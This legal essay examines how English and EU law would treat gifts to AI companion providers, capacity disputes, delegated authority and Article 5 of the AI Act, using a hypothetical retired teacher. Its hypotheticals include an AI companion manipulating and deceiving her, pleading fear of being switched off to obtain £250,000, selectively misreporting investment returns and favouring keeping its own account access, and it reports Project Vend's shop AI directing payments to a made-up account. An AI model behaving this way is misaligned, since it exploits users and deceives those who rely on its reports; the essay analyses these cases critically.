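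The teacher might have a stronger case if the provider had first led her to pass up her alternatives. In *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* (2012), one of the few cases in which a lawful threat amounted to duress, shipowners broke their contract but promised to provide another ship and pay full compensation, so the customers stopped looking for a ship elsewhere. Once it was too late to find one, the owners refused to provide the replacement unless the customers gave up their claims. Similarly, a provider might assure the teacher that her companion was safe, so that she saw no need to copy her conversations or move to a rival service, and then give her two days' notice of the deletion. Unlike the customers, she would have no earlier legal claim to give up, so a court would have to extend the existing cases. There is a reasonable argument for doing so, because English judges have developed these rules mainly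 for companies bargaining with each other, and she is a retired woman trying to keep a friend.

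## Does believing that an AI is conscious cast doubt on a donor's mental capacity?

Claims of undue influence, unconscionability and duress usually involve somebody's treatment of the donor. Capacity depends only on the donor's mind, so a relative who can't show that the provider did anything wrong may challenge that instead. If the retired teacher's son learned that she had paid £250,000 because she thought her companion might be conscious, he might argue in court that her belief showed she lacked capacity. He would probably fail, because an English judge would ask whether she could understand and weigh this particular gift, and people with very odd beliefs can do that.

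### The tests for wills and for other decisions

English courts judge wills by a test that Chief Justice Cockburn set out in the Queen's Bench's *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). According to the key passage, quoted in the case digest *Test for Capacity to Execute Will*, a person making a will must meet four conditions:

1. She understands what making a will means and what effects it has.
2. She understands the extent of the property she is leaving.
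3. She can appreciate the claims she ought to consider, such as those of her children.
4. No disorder of the mind poisons her affections, and no insane delusion leads her to make a gift that she would not otherwise have made.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for most other decisions about a living person's money, care or treatment. It presumes that a person has capacity until somebody proves otherwise. She lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a decision. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as incapable, and they may not do so merely because her decision is unwise.

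Giving five-eighths of one's savings to a software company is probably unwise. That might prompt a doctor or solicitor to look more closely at the teacher's state of mind, but it doesn't prove incapacity.

The Law Commission thinks it "unprincipled and confusing" to have two tests of capacity to make a will, Today's Wills and Probate reports. Judges now apply *Banks* after a person has died, while the Court of Protection applies the Act when deciding whether a living person can make a will. The Commission would use the Act's test for both, according to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*. It would also lower the minimum age for making a will from 18 to 16, so some 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI companions could leave money to a provider.

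### Larger gifts require more understanding

It is less clear which test applies when a court looks back at a lifetime gift. In *Kicks & Anor v Leigh* (2014), the High Court found that earlier judges had disagreed, and chose the older common law rule from *Re Beaney*. In *Re Beaney*, a mother with advanced dementia had given her only valuable asset to one of her three children. The court held that the understanding a donor needs depends on the size of the gift. A low degree is enough if the gift is trivial compared with what she owns, but giving away her only valuable asset requires as much understanding as making a will.

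The teacher's gift is closer to the upper end of that scale. She would need to be able to understand that the company would own the money, that £150,000 would have to last her the rest of her life, and that her son would inherit much less.

*Kicks* shows how hard it can be to prove incapacity. Joyce Smith, who was in her eighties, sold her house in 2010, and the proceeds of £292,899.92 went to her daughter and son-in-law. After she died, two of her grandchildren claimed that she had lacked capacity. She had scored 23 on a common test for dementia, which her GP took as a sign of very mild impairment, but had done badly on another memory test. Doctors suspected that poor blood supply had affected her brain. But a solicitor who met her five months before the gift had no concerns, and the grandchildren called no expert witness. The judge decided they had not proved their case.

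He also held that the question was whether Mrs Smith could have understood the gift if somebody had explained it fully, not whether she did understand it. By the same reasoning, the teacher would not lack capacity just because she thought the money would belong to her companion. Her son would have to show that she could not understand the truth even with an explanation.

### When a delusion affects a gift

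John Banks, whose will led to the 1870 test, had spent time in an asylum. He believed that a man named Featherstone Alexander was pursuing him, although Alexander was dead, and that evil spirits visibly tormented him. He was also careful with money. On the day he gave instructions for his will, he worked out what his cottages earned and offered to lease them to his agent for slightly less. He left his property to his niece. The Queen's Bench upheld the will because his delusions had not influenced it.

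In *Kostic v Chaplin* (2007), by contrast, the court held invalid the wills of a man with a delusional disorder who had left his entire estate to the Conservative Party. He believed that dark forces were conspiring against him with his family's help, and that the party could save the world from them. The problem was that his illness had led him to choose the party, not the choice itself, since many sane people leave money to the Conservatives.

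American courts call this ground insane delusion. Casebriefs' *In re Estate of Strittmater* explains that a person may be generally capable of making a will, but a delusion can still invalidate one provision or the whole document. The challenger must prove that the person held a false belief against all the evidence and that the belief caused the gift. In most states, a belief counts as an insane delusion if no rational person in the same position could have reached it, but in some, a belief with any factual basis does not count.

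Many wills survive a challenge because it must be proved that a delusion affected their terms. In *Breeden v Stone* (2000), a Colorado man who used cocaine heavily and believed that the government was spying on him left everything to a friend. The state's supreme court upheld his will because his delusions had not affected that choice.

### Wills made on the advice of the dead

In the nineteenth century, courts often dealt with spiritualists, who believed that the dead could communicate through mediums. In *Lyon v Home*, an English judge undid a widow's gifts because of a medium's influence over her. American judges sometimes also had to consider whether a spiritualist was sane.

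*Thompson v. Hawks and Others* (Circuit Court, D. Indiana, 1883) concerned John Thompson, who died at 76 and left everything to a medium, Amanda Hawks. He believed that his two dead wives sent him messages, and he tried to obey even their instruction to keep the cow away from the rosebushes. He carried coffee and delicacies to Hawks in a basket for her to forward to his wives. He told several people that his wives had directed him, through her, to dispose of his property, and had warned him against his son George, his only child.

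George sued, and Judge Gresham set the will aside. The judge declined to discuss whether spiritualists in general could make valid wills. His reasons were that Thompson's mind was already weak when Hawks met him as a medium, that spiritualism had come to dominate his life, and that she had used his belief to turn him against his son and get his property. The decision therefore combines incapacity with undue influence, so it gives little help to someone challenging a gift by a mentally healthy believer whom nobody exploited.

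A note by Wayland E. Benjamin, printed after the Circuit Court's judgment, summarises two cases in which courts upheld the believers' wills. In one, *Robinson v Adams*, a woman thought that her dead husband had dictated or approved her will, and that a demon helped her son-in-law to control her daughter's affections. The appeal court held that it was for the jury to decide whether these beliefs were insane delusions that had affected the will, and it affirmed the decision to uphold the will.

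In the other case, *Smith's Will*, a man consulted mediums about his business and his inventions. He followed the spirits' advice when it agreed with his own judgement, taking it to come from a reliable spirit, and otherwise ignored it as the work of a liar. The Wisconsin court upheld his will because he had subordinated his faith entirely to his own judgement.

The court had a sensible reason to find Smith's method of consulting the dead reassuring. A donor who often rejects her companion's advice is probably still thinking for herself. The method would work less well with a chatbot that learns what its user thinks and agrees with her, because she would rarely have reason to reject its advice. If the teacher said that she followed her companion only when she thought it was right, a court would want to know how often they had disagreed.

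### Louisa Strittmater's will

Louisa Strittmater left her estate to the National Woman's Party, which campaigned for equal rights. According to Quimbee's *In re Strittmater's Estate*, she signed the will in October 1944 and died that December, and her only surviving relatives were cousins she rarely saw. Her doctor, a general practitioner, testified that she had suffered from paranoia with a split personality.

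The judge, John Bigelow, set the will aside because he found that insane delusions about men had led her to leave her estate to the party. *Court Sets Aside Will Typifying Spinster's Hatred of Men*, a newspaper article from the time, put the estate at $15,000 and reported Bigelow's view that her hatred of men went beyond sanity. New Jersey's highest court affirmed his decision by ten votes to two in *In Re the Estate of Strittmater* (1947), without adding reasons of its own.

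The case for the decision is that Strittmater did show signs of disturbance. She had loved her parents deeply, but years after their deaths she wrote bitter comments about them in books and on photographs. Her feminism could have been part of an illness.

Critics object that the court treated an unpopular opinion as madness, and the dates in Casebriefs support them. The donor joined the party in 1925 and still admired her parents in 1934, so she had supported the cause for at least nine years before her feelings about them changed. Judge Bigelow acknowledged that she had dealt quite normally with her lawyer and her bank. Many women with no mental illness also thought men treated them unjustly and gave the party money. Under the *Banks* test, a delusion defeats a gift only if the person would not have made it with a sound mind, and her long support for the party suggests she might well have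 made this one anyway.

A donor who cares about digital minds could face the same prejudice. Her relatives may find her cause ridiculous, and a judge may agree with them. Strittmater's case is a good reason to insist on evidence of a disorder and of its effect on the gift.

### The belief that AI systems may be conscious

A belief is a delusion only if the evidence clearly rules it out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults about when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The researchers' median estimates were a 1% chance of such systems existing by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's were 5%, 30% and 60%.

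Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 experts similar questions, and their median estimate was a 20% chance of digital minds by 2030. People who study digital minds may be more likely to expect them, but the broader survey of AI researchers also shows that many informed people take the possibility seriously.

These figures do not support someone who is certain that her present companion is conscious, since the median researcher thought it very unlikely that any system was conscious in 2024. But Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and psychiatrists don't usually count a belief as a delusion if it is common in a person's own culture. The belief may still be false, and some people may mean it loosely. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study said that the chatbot Day "has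 a mind of its own", which people also say of unreliable cars without meaning that they are conscious.

A donor doesn't need to be certain that her AI companion is conscious. If she accepts Shulman and Bostrom's argument, even a small chance that it has experiences may be enough for her to give. Her belief that such a being would deserve support is a moral view, and courts have no evidence that could prove it false. Experiments in which a warmer chatbot slightly strengthened belief in AI consciousness suggest that she may hold her belief for poor reasons, but many sane people hold beliefs for poor reasons.

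Although a legislature can decide how the state treats AI systems, its declaring something doesn't make it irrational to doubt it. If Ohio passed House Bill 469, with its clause declaring AI systems nonsentient, a donor's disagreement with that clause would not show that the donor was deluded, though an heir might argue that it did.

### The belief that a companion loves her

"My companion loves me" is a stronger claim. It may only mean that the companion behaves affectionately, which is true and could be a good reason to value it. If the teacher means that it has feelings for her, she is assuming that it is conscious and that its words reveal what it feels. The second assumption is doubtful, because a company can train a chatbot to express love to millions of people.

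But the teacher has some evidence that her companion loves her, since it has told her so every evening for two years. In erotomania, a patient has the delusion that somebody, often a celebrity or near stranger, is secretly in love with them, and invents signs of that love. The teacher is more like a woman who believes a fortune-hunter's promises. Most people would call that woman mistaken or deceived, and the law can help her on those grounds without finding her insane.

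The donor's reaction to new information would be a useful guide to her capacity. Suppose her solicitor showed her a document in which the provider instructed every AI companion to profess love to its user. If she considered this and concluded that her companion probably loved her anyway, her argument would be weak, but she would still be weighing evidence. It would be more worrying if she decided that the solicitor had forged the document to separate her from her companion.

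### The belief that a companion has chosen her for a secret mission

This belief comes closest to a traditional delusion. It concerns checkable facts, and people with psychotic illnesses often believe they have a special mission.

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California on behalf of the estate of his son Jonathan. His complaint alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini presented itself as Jonathan's sentient wife and drew him into covert missions for her sake. According to the complaint, it sent him to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a lorry carrying a humanoid robot. He went, but no lorry came. Google has responded that Gemini made clear to him that it was an AI. These are allegations, not court findings, and they concern missions rather than a gift.

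Suppose the teacher's companion told her that hidden enemies were holding it captive, that it had chosen her to free it, and that she must pay £250,000 for secret servers. If she believed this because she had trusted the companion for years, she might simply be the victim of a lie. She would have a delusion in the legal sense if the promised date of the companion's escape passed, her son proved that the servers did not exist, and she concluded that he was one of the enemies.

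The delusion would undermine a payment for the servers, but not every financial decision she made that month. If she also left her house to her son in a will she had planned for years, that gift could stand, as John Banks's did.

### What clinicians have reported

Psychiatrists have begun to describe patients whose delusions developed during long conversations with chatbots. *Delusions by Design?* (Morrin et al., 2025), which draws mostly on press reports, found recurring beliefs that the user had received a spiritual revelation, was talking to a sentient or godlike being, or was loved by the AI. The press reports cover people who came to harm, so they can't show how many healthy users believe the same things. They therefore don't justify regarding every donor who holds one of these beliefs as ill, though a clinician who often sees them in psychotic patients may be inclined to do so.

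Pierre and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account in *"You're Not Crazy"*. Their patient was a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs showed that the chatbot's replies had encouraged this belief. She was also taking prescribed stimulants and had gone without sleep, so the doctors could not say how much the chatbot had contributed. Thompson's medium offered him much the same service, but she wanted his property, whereas the chatbot made no requests of the woman.

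There are a few larger sources, but they are crude. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by making delusions worse. Doctors often don't ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate is based on the company's own reading of conversations and includes people who were already ill.

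None of this establishes how often chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use may be partly a result of the illness. A court assessing capacity doesn't need to settle the cause, because a donor who was too ill to weigh her gift lacked capacity whether or not a chatbot made her ill.

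### Capable but manipulated

A person can be capable of making a gift and still not make it freely. Joyce Smith's grandchildren failed to prove that she lacked capacity, but the High Court of Justice set her gift aside for undue influence. It found that her daughter had taken her from her home and put her in a care home against her wishes, and had told the staff to keep other relatives away. Mrs Smith was afraid of upsetting the only daughter she had left, and nobody independent had advised her about the gift. The daughter's case was harder to defend because she had ignored court orders and so could not present evidence of her own.

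The retired teacher could pass every capacity test more easily than Mrs Smith did. Suppose a psychiatrist sees her the day before she pays. She explains that the company will own the money and may still retire her companion, that she will have £150,000 left, and that her son may be hurt. She puts the chance that the companion is conscious at perhaps one in ten, and can say what evidence would change her mind. The psychiatrist finds no sign of illness and certifies that she has capacity.

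The transcripts might show that the companion had steered her away from her doubts and falsely told her that hundreds of other users had already given. She would then be reasoning properly from information that the companion had selected or made up. The psychiatrist could easily miss this, because a capacity assessment tests whether a person can reason about a decision and doesn't normally include reading two years of their messages.

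Her son would therefore do better to argue that she was misled or unduly influenced. If he argued that she lacked mental capacity, the provider could answer with the psychiatrist's certificate. He would also be asking a judge to declare his mother unfit to make a decision she understood, when his complaint was about how the companion had persuaded her.

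## Is consent to hand over authority judged differently from a gift of money?

A gift of money needs consent only once, so a psychiatrist who examines the retired teacher the day before she pays £250,000 is assessing the only decision she has to make. Authority needs continuing consent, because whoever receives it uses it over time. If she lets her companion manage her savings, it may make hundreds of decisions she never hears about, and they have her consent only while she accepts the arrangement.

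She can usually take authority back, which makes it less dangerous than a gift. If she allows the companion to spend up to £500 a month, it can spend at most £6,000 in a year, and she can withdraw permission after the first month. But whoever holds the authority can influence whether she withdraws it. Someone who manages her money largely controls what she learns about it, and a companion can also talk to her about it every evening.

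### Who can hold authority

English law has several forms of authority, which differ in how easily the donor can change her mind.

| Form | Who can hold it | How the donor can end it | If she loses capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, including an ordinary power of attorney | A person or company | Usually just by telling the agent | It normally ends |
| Lasting power of attorney | An adult or, for property only, a trust corporation | By revoking it while she has capacity | It continues |
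| Trusteeship | A person or company able to own property | Usually she can't, unless she kept a power to do so | It continues |
| Guardianship of a child after her death | An individual | By changing the appointment before she dies | It stands |

An AI system can't hold any of these positions, since it isn't a legal person. When someone tells software to pay her gas bill, the law will probably treat the payment as her own act, carried out with a tool.

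The rules for lasting powers exclude most companies too. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* accepts only trust corporations, such as the Public Trustee or a company entitled to act as a custodian trustee. The same limits apply to a deputy, whom a court appoints for someone who has already lost capacity. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s19* shows that a deputy must also consent to the job. A large provider could perhaps set up a subsidiary that qualified as a trust corporation and let its model make the decisions. The subsidiary would then be the attorney and owe the donor an attorney's duties.

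### Following an AI's advice

A human attorney can ask a chatbot what to do, but under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* she must reasonably believe that each decision is in the donor's best interests. If she sold the donor's house and could say only that the chatbot had recommended it, she would have trouble showing that she had formed any belief of her own. If she had checked its reasoning and asked an estate agent, it would hardly matter that the idea came from a chatbot.

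The donor could also give the AI a role in the lasting power of attorney. According to Mental Health Law Online's *MCA s9 text*, an attorney's authority is subject to any conditions in that document. The teacher could probably require her son, as attorney, to consult her AI companion before selling her house. A clause requiring him to obey the companion would conflict with his duty to judge her interests himself, and a court can remove an ineffective clause.

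Trustees have a similar duty to think for themselves. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees of a family fund had signed whatever the man who set it up put in front of them, without realising they had any choice. The judge held that the decisions had no effect because the trustees had never considered them. By analogy, a trustee who simply carried out a chatbot's instructions would not be exercising her discretion.

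An AI's advice can turn into control without anybody deciding that it should. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, leave open whether an AI can have true authority, which may require moral responsibility. If it does, an AI that gives orders is like a small child bossing her older siblings about, who may play along but have no duty to obey. But they expect people to defer to a system that keeps proving competent, so it could gain informal authority that nobody granted. They also warn that AI systems can hide who is really in control, because a provider may keep more influence over its system than it admits. A son who always does what his mother's AI companion suggests may in effect be letting a software company run her affairs, while he remains legally responsible for the results.

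### The certificate

The teacher could send £250,000 to a provider without speaking to anyone first, but to make a lasting power of attorney she would need a certificate from someone other than the attorney. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, this person must certify that, in their opinion, she understands the document's purpose and the scope of the authority it gives when she signs, nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce her to create the power, and nothing else prevents her from creating it.

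Fielding Porter's *Ruling that LPAs not valid upheld* describes a woman who had made powers of attorney in favour of one daughter. She told an official visitor she wanted all three of her children to decide things together, and couldn't explain why she had appointed only one. A judge found the powers invalid even though somebody had signed the certificate, and a higher judge upheld that decision in *TA v Public Guardian* (2023). 3PB's *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update* quotes the first judge, who said that a certificate provider has to give an opinion, "not just to witness a signature".

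The Act does not limit whose pressure counts. If the teacher's AI companion had urged her every night for a month to appoint a particular person, the certifier ought to consider that, even if the person she appointed knew nothing about it. *The role of a certificate provider for a lasting power of attorney*, an article for nurses, recommends meeting the donor in private if possible and looking for signs of manipulation by the attorneys "or others". To meet privately, a donor with an AI companion would have to leave her phone in another room. The certifier would also have to know that the companion existed, so it would be sensible to ask whether she has one.

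The certificate covers only the moment of signing, and the law relies on other protections after that. If an attorney applies to register the power and the donor objects, the Public Guardian can't register it unless a court finds that she lacks the capacity to object. She doesn't have to give a good reason. The Court of Protection can later revoke a power obtained by fraud or undue pressure, or one that an attorney is using against her interests. An attorney's power to make gifts is also narrow. He can give reasonable presents on customary occasions such as birthdays, and make reasonable donations to charities that she might have supported. The teacher can give £250,000 to a chatbot company herself, but her attorney would need the court's permission to do it for her.

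### The Abu Dhabi will

The mother in Abu Dhabi who wants ChatGPT to advise her son's guardians can't renew her consent, because the arrangement would begin only at her death. BSA Law's *Civil Will in the Emirate of Abu Dhabi* explains that foreigners there can appoint guardians for their minor children by will. Her draft also sets out how the guardians should make decisions.

According to Khaleej Times, the guardians would consult ChatGPT about his school, where he lives, non-urgent medical treatment, his religious upbringing and contact with her family. They would give it the facts of the case and a written record of her values. The AI must not claim to speak for her or to know what she would have decided. The guardians would have the final say, and ignoring the procedure would not automatically invalidate their decision. The newspaper published its article on October 12, 2026, and there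 seems to have been no report since then that the will was registered.

The draft replaces the mother's continuing consent with other people's supervision. Each year until the boy is 18, the guardian would review how he was doing and whether the record still suited him. He would take part in the reviews once he was able, and his wishes would count for more as he grew older. A separate human adviser would check at least once a year whether the AI system was still suitable. These are good safeguards because the boy is the person most affected and never agreed to the arrangement.

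*ChatGPT, please look after my son*, in Spear's, quotes a draft petition under which the guardian must record each question, the output and the decision, "with any reason for departing from the output". A guardian who follows the output apparently needs no reason. This could give ChatGPT more influence than intended, because a tired or nervous guardian who knows that a court might read the record could easily find it safer to agree. It would be fairer to ask for reasons either way.

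Byron James, the lawyer whose firm drafted the will, told Khaleej Times that he did not want it to depend on a particular version of a commercial product, because what matters is continuity of the mother's wishes. That is sensible, but two versions of ChatGPT might give opposite advice about a boarding school based on the same record. English law forbids a lasting power of attorney that lets the attorney appoint his own successor, so the donor always knows whom she has chosen, but a provider can replace the model behind a familiar name at any time.

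### Letting an AI handle real money

In the summer of 2025 Nathan Smith, an American high-school student, gave ChatGPT $100 to invest in shares and published the results online. He planned to run the experiment for six months. ChatGPT could buy only whole shares in American companies worth less than $300 million each. ChatGPT chose what to buy and sell, and Smith sent it market data and placed the orders himself.

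Smith's consent is easy to accept, mainly because of these limits. He could afford to lose the whole sum, and the authority had an end date. He also placed the orders himself, but this protected him less than it seems to, because the point of the experiment was to do what ChatGPT decided, much as the trustees in *Turner* did what they were told. He could still have refused an order that alarmed him.

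Anthropic gave an AI more direct control that year in an experiment called Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It set prices and ordered stock, while people did the physical work. Customers talked it into giving discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into a made-up account. Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800. So a person who lets an AI manage her money also has to worry about everyone else who can talk to it. If the teacher's companion reads her emails, a fraudster might be able to persuade the companion instead of her.

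### Can someone consent to give up future choice?

All these arrangements leave the donor, or someone acting for her, a way out. Philosophers have long argued about whether a person can validly consent to an arrangement with no way out, and the usual example is selling oneself into slavery.

John Stuart Mill generally opposed interfering with a person's choices for his own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that the law should treat a person's sale of himself into slavery as void. He reasoned that we respect a person's voluntary choices out of regard for his liberty, and that by selling himself he gives up all future use of that liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

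Joel Feinberg argued in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) and *Harm to Self* (1986) that Mill's rejection of slavery contracts conflicts with his own opposition to paternalism. If a person is really in charge of his life, he should be able to sign it away. Feinberg still thought a state could refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because few people would agree to one with full understanding and no pressure, tests to identify those people would be expensive and unreliable, and a mistake would be terrible. The state may therefore presume that no such agreement is voluntary. He also held that a choice needs to be more fully voluntary the riskier and less reversible it is.

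Suppose the teacher wants to give her companion permanent control of all her money, with no right to take it back, because she is sure it will manage the money better than she can. Mill's argument applies only in part, since she would still decide where to live and whom to see. He also thought that people should have some freedom to back out of nearly any engagement, with a possible exception for those about money. Feinberg would ask how voluntary her choice was, which is hard to establish after two years of private conversations with the companion that would take control. Feinberg's reasoning seems the better guide here because it explains why permanence calls for stronger evidence of consent, without implying that she is a slave.

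English law lets people give up control of property permanently. The teacher could put her savings into a trust that she had no power to end, and the trustees would manage them even if she later changed her mind. But the trustees would owe duties that a court could enforce.

A milder form of self-binding may protect her. Earp and colleagues suggest that competent users could choose to let an AI override them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The teacher might tell her companion to hold any payment over £5,000 to a stranger for 48 hours, even if she begged it to hurry. Ulysses could trust his crew because they gained nothing by keeping him tied up. The companion might gain from keeping its access to her account, so she should never let it delay an instruction to remove that access.

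### What would count as fresh consent?

Now suppose the teacher instead keeps her £400,000 but lets the companion control her bank account. It pays her bills, moves her savings and chooses investments. On the first of each month it sends her a cheerful summary and advises her to continue. She has pressed "yes" 36 times in three years.

The provider could say that this is more consent than most arrangements get. People renew insurance policies with less thought, and human financial advisers also recommend that clients keep them on. The companion's advice may even be right. However, she may have decided for herself only the first time and agreed the other 35 times out of habit, and the companion recommended each renewal when its own job depended on her agreeing.

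In 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began requiring apps that read people's bank data to ask customers every 90 days whether they still agreed. This stops a forgotten app from reading a customer's data indefinitely. But the app itself asks the question, which is a much greater weakness if the customer is attached to it.

Her renewal would mean more if her information didn't come from the companion. Suppose her savings earned 3% last year, or £12,000, when an ordinary savings account would have paid 4%, or £16,000. The companion could truthfully report that she had gained about £1,000 a month without mentioning that she could have earned £4,000 more over the year. Her bank or an accountant could send her both figures, and someone other than the companion could ask whether she wanted to continue the arrangement.

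She also needs to be able to refuse without losing her companion. If it would be hurt, or the provider would charge more for conversation alone, then she is agreeing partly so that she can keep talking to it. A provider could avoid this by separating the two services, so that she can switch off the banking and still chat.

Handing over authority can also make it hard to take back. After three years she may no longer know when her council tax is due or how to log in to her savings account, and stopping would then feel impossible even if nobody pressed her to continue. She could guard against this by running the account herself for one month each year. If she then handed it back to the digital mind, she would be doing so while still able to run it herself. Some people would find this a nuisance, and someone with failing eyesight might not manage it, but a human helper could take over for that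 month.

Asking more often wouldn't necessarily help, because people soon learn to press "yes" without reading. It would probably be better for the authority to lapse after a year unless she renewed it, and for her bank to ask sooner if something important changed, such as the companion's spending limit or the model behind it. Her general permission also shouldn't cover payments to the provider beyond its agreed fee. An agent may not profit from his position without his principal's informed consent, so she would have to approve any extra payment separately, and a large one would raise the same doubts as the £250,000 gift.

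None of this works if her memory fails. Any authority she had given an ordinary agent would normally end when she lost mental capacity, but the companion software would keep paying bills and sending its monthly question, and she might keep pressing "yes". Before that happens, she could give her son or a friend a lasting power of attorney, so that they could read the bank statements and turn off the companion's access.

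## What do current rules forbid an AI system to do to a potential donor?

A court can undo a gift if the donor made it under undue influence or duress, or lacked the capacity to make it. Conduct rules govern how a provider may let its AI treat people, and an authority can enforce them even if nobody has given anything.

The General Medical Council forbids British doctors to encourage patients to give, lend or bequeath money that will benefit the doctor. No legislature seems to have written an equally direct rule for AI companions, so a regulator would have to rely on broader rules about manipulation.

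The broadest rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act isn't part of English law, so suppose the retired teacher has moved to Dublin. Every evening for a month, her companion asks her to pay into the fund for its upkeep. It says it is afraid of being switched off, that only she can save it, and that the fund closes on Friday. She pays £250,000, although the fund has no closing date and nobody plans to switch the companion off.

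### Manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) bans a practice only if it meets four conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain at length:

1. A person or company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort somebody's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
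4. The result causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The provider clearly meets the first condition. If it built the companion on another company's general-purpose model, that company has duties too. The Commission expects the model's developer to take feasible precautions against manipulation it can reasonably foresee.

The false deadline and the false danger look like deceptive techniques. The companion's claim to be afraid is harder to classify, because nobody can prove what it feels, if anything. Telling a lonely woman that only she can save the companion is probably manipulative, because the Commission's examples include personalised messages that exploit someone's vulnerabilities. None of this is subliminal, because she reads every message.

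According to the Commission, the ban can apply even if the provider never meant the companion to say these things, because it covers a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or because manipulation earned it better ratings in training. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the provider took appropriate precautions, and is similarly lenient about a chatbot that occasionally makes things up. This leniency might extend to a companion that invented a deadline once, but probably not to one that repeated it for a month.

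This reading helps donors, but a court could reject it because the guidelines aren't binding. The Act says "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and a provider could argue that "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive", so someone must have intended to manipulate or deceive. The Commission also says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. But the Act expressly covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, which would be odd if a company always had to intend the distortion.

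The third condition concerns whether the teacher could still make an informed decision. The Commission thinks that to do so, she must know her options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting her behaviour. Few users of AI companions know the last of these. An authority would only have to prove that the technique was likely or able to change her decision, not that she would otherwise have kept the money.

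The Commission's usual standard is an average person within the targeted group, so the provider might argue that an average adult wouldn't hand over £250,000 because a chatbot pleaded. But the Commission also allows an authority to consider a particular individual if the manipulation was closely tailored to her, and a companion that remembers two years of her conversations can hardly avoid tailoring its requests.

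The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The Commission says such persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves the person able to judge for herself. The companion could therefore tell the teacher that its upkeep costs more than her subscription, that the company would own her gift, and that the company hasn't promised to keep it running. The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. As a condition, this would be too strict, since every honest charity appeal asks the donor to give up money.

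### How much harm is enough?

Financial loss can be significant harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the loss is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. If a 71-year-old woman lost five-eighths of her savings and had little chance of earning them back, that would very probably qualify. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen gave a chatbot would not, no matter how the chatbot had obtained it.

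This condition leaves a large gap. If the companion told the same lies to 5,000 users and got £50 from each, the provider would collect the same £250,000 but probably wouldn't break Article 5, because the Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant. EU consumer law could fill part of the gap, since it bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

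The Commission gives an example close to the teacher's case, a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements and push them into very harmful financial decisions. Another example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. But a companion may lawfully be human-like and appealing, and keep people engaged, if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Article 5 therefore allows the provider to build a companion that the teacher will love, though it may forbid the appeal for £250,000.

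### Why loneliness doesn't count

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The enforcing authority must also show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

A 71-year-old donor fits only if her susceptibility results from her age. The Commission has in mind older people with reduced cognitive capacity or trouble with complicated technology, and the teacher has neither. She is susceptible because she is attached to the companion, as a 30-year-old could be. Her case would be stronger if the provider had aimed its appeals at users over 70 because they were easier to confuse.

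The Commission expressly excludes loneliness from the "specific" social or economic situations covered by Article 5(1)(b), because anybody can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness can still break Article 5(1)(a), but the authority then has to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique. Both rules protect a donor with dementia, but only Article 5(1)(a) protects a healthy widow who talks to nobody but her AI companion.

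Teo and colleagues argue more generally that the AI Act is a poor fit for the timing, intentions and relationships involved in harms from AI companions. The guidelines address some of this criticism, since they recognise that psychological harm can build up slowly and don't require intent. They do less to address the criticism about relationships. Attachment may grow through hundreds of conversations that are each harmless, and an authority looking for a prohibited technique might not find one in any of them.

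### Complaints and fines

The teacher's son could complain to the Irish authorities without her permission, because anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may do so. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the Act uses the lower figure, so a provider with a turnover of €30 million could be fined at most €2.1 million. None of the fine would go to the teacher, who would have to rely on national law to get her £250,000 back.

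No authority appears to have fined a companion provider under Article 5 so far. Italy fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in May 2025, but for breaches of data protection law. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that the regulator found Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had unclear privacy notices and did not verify ages. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, but these bans don't concern donors.

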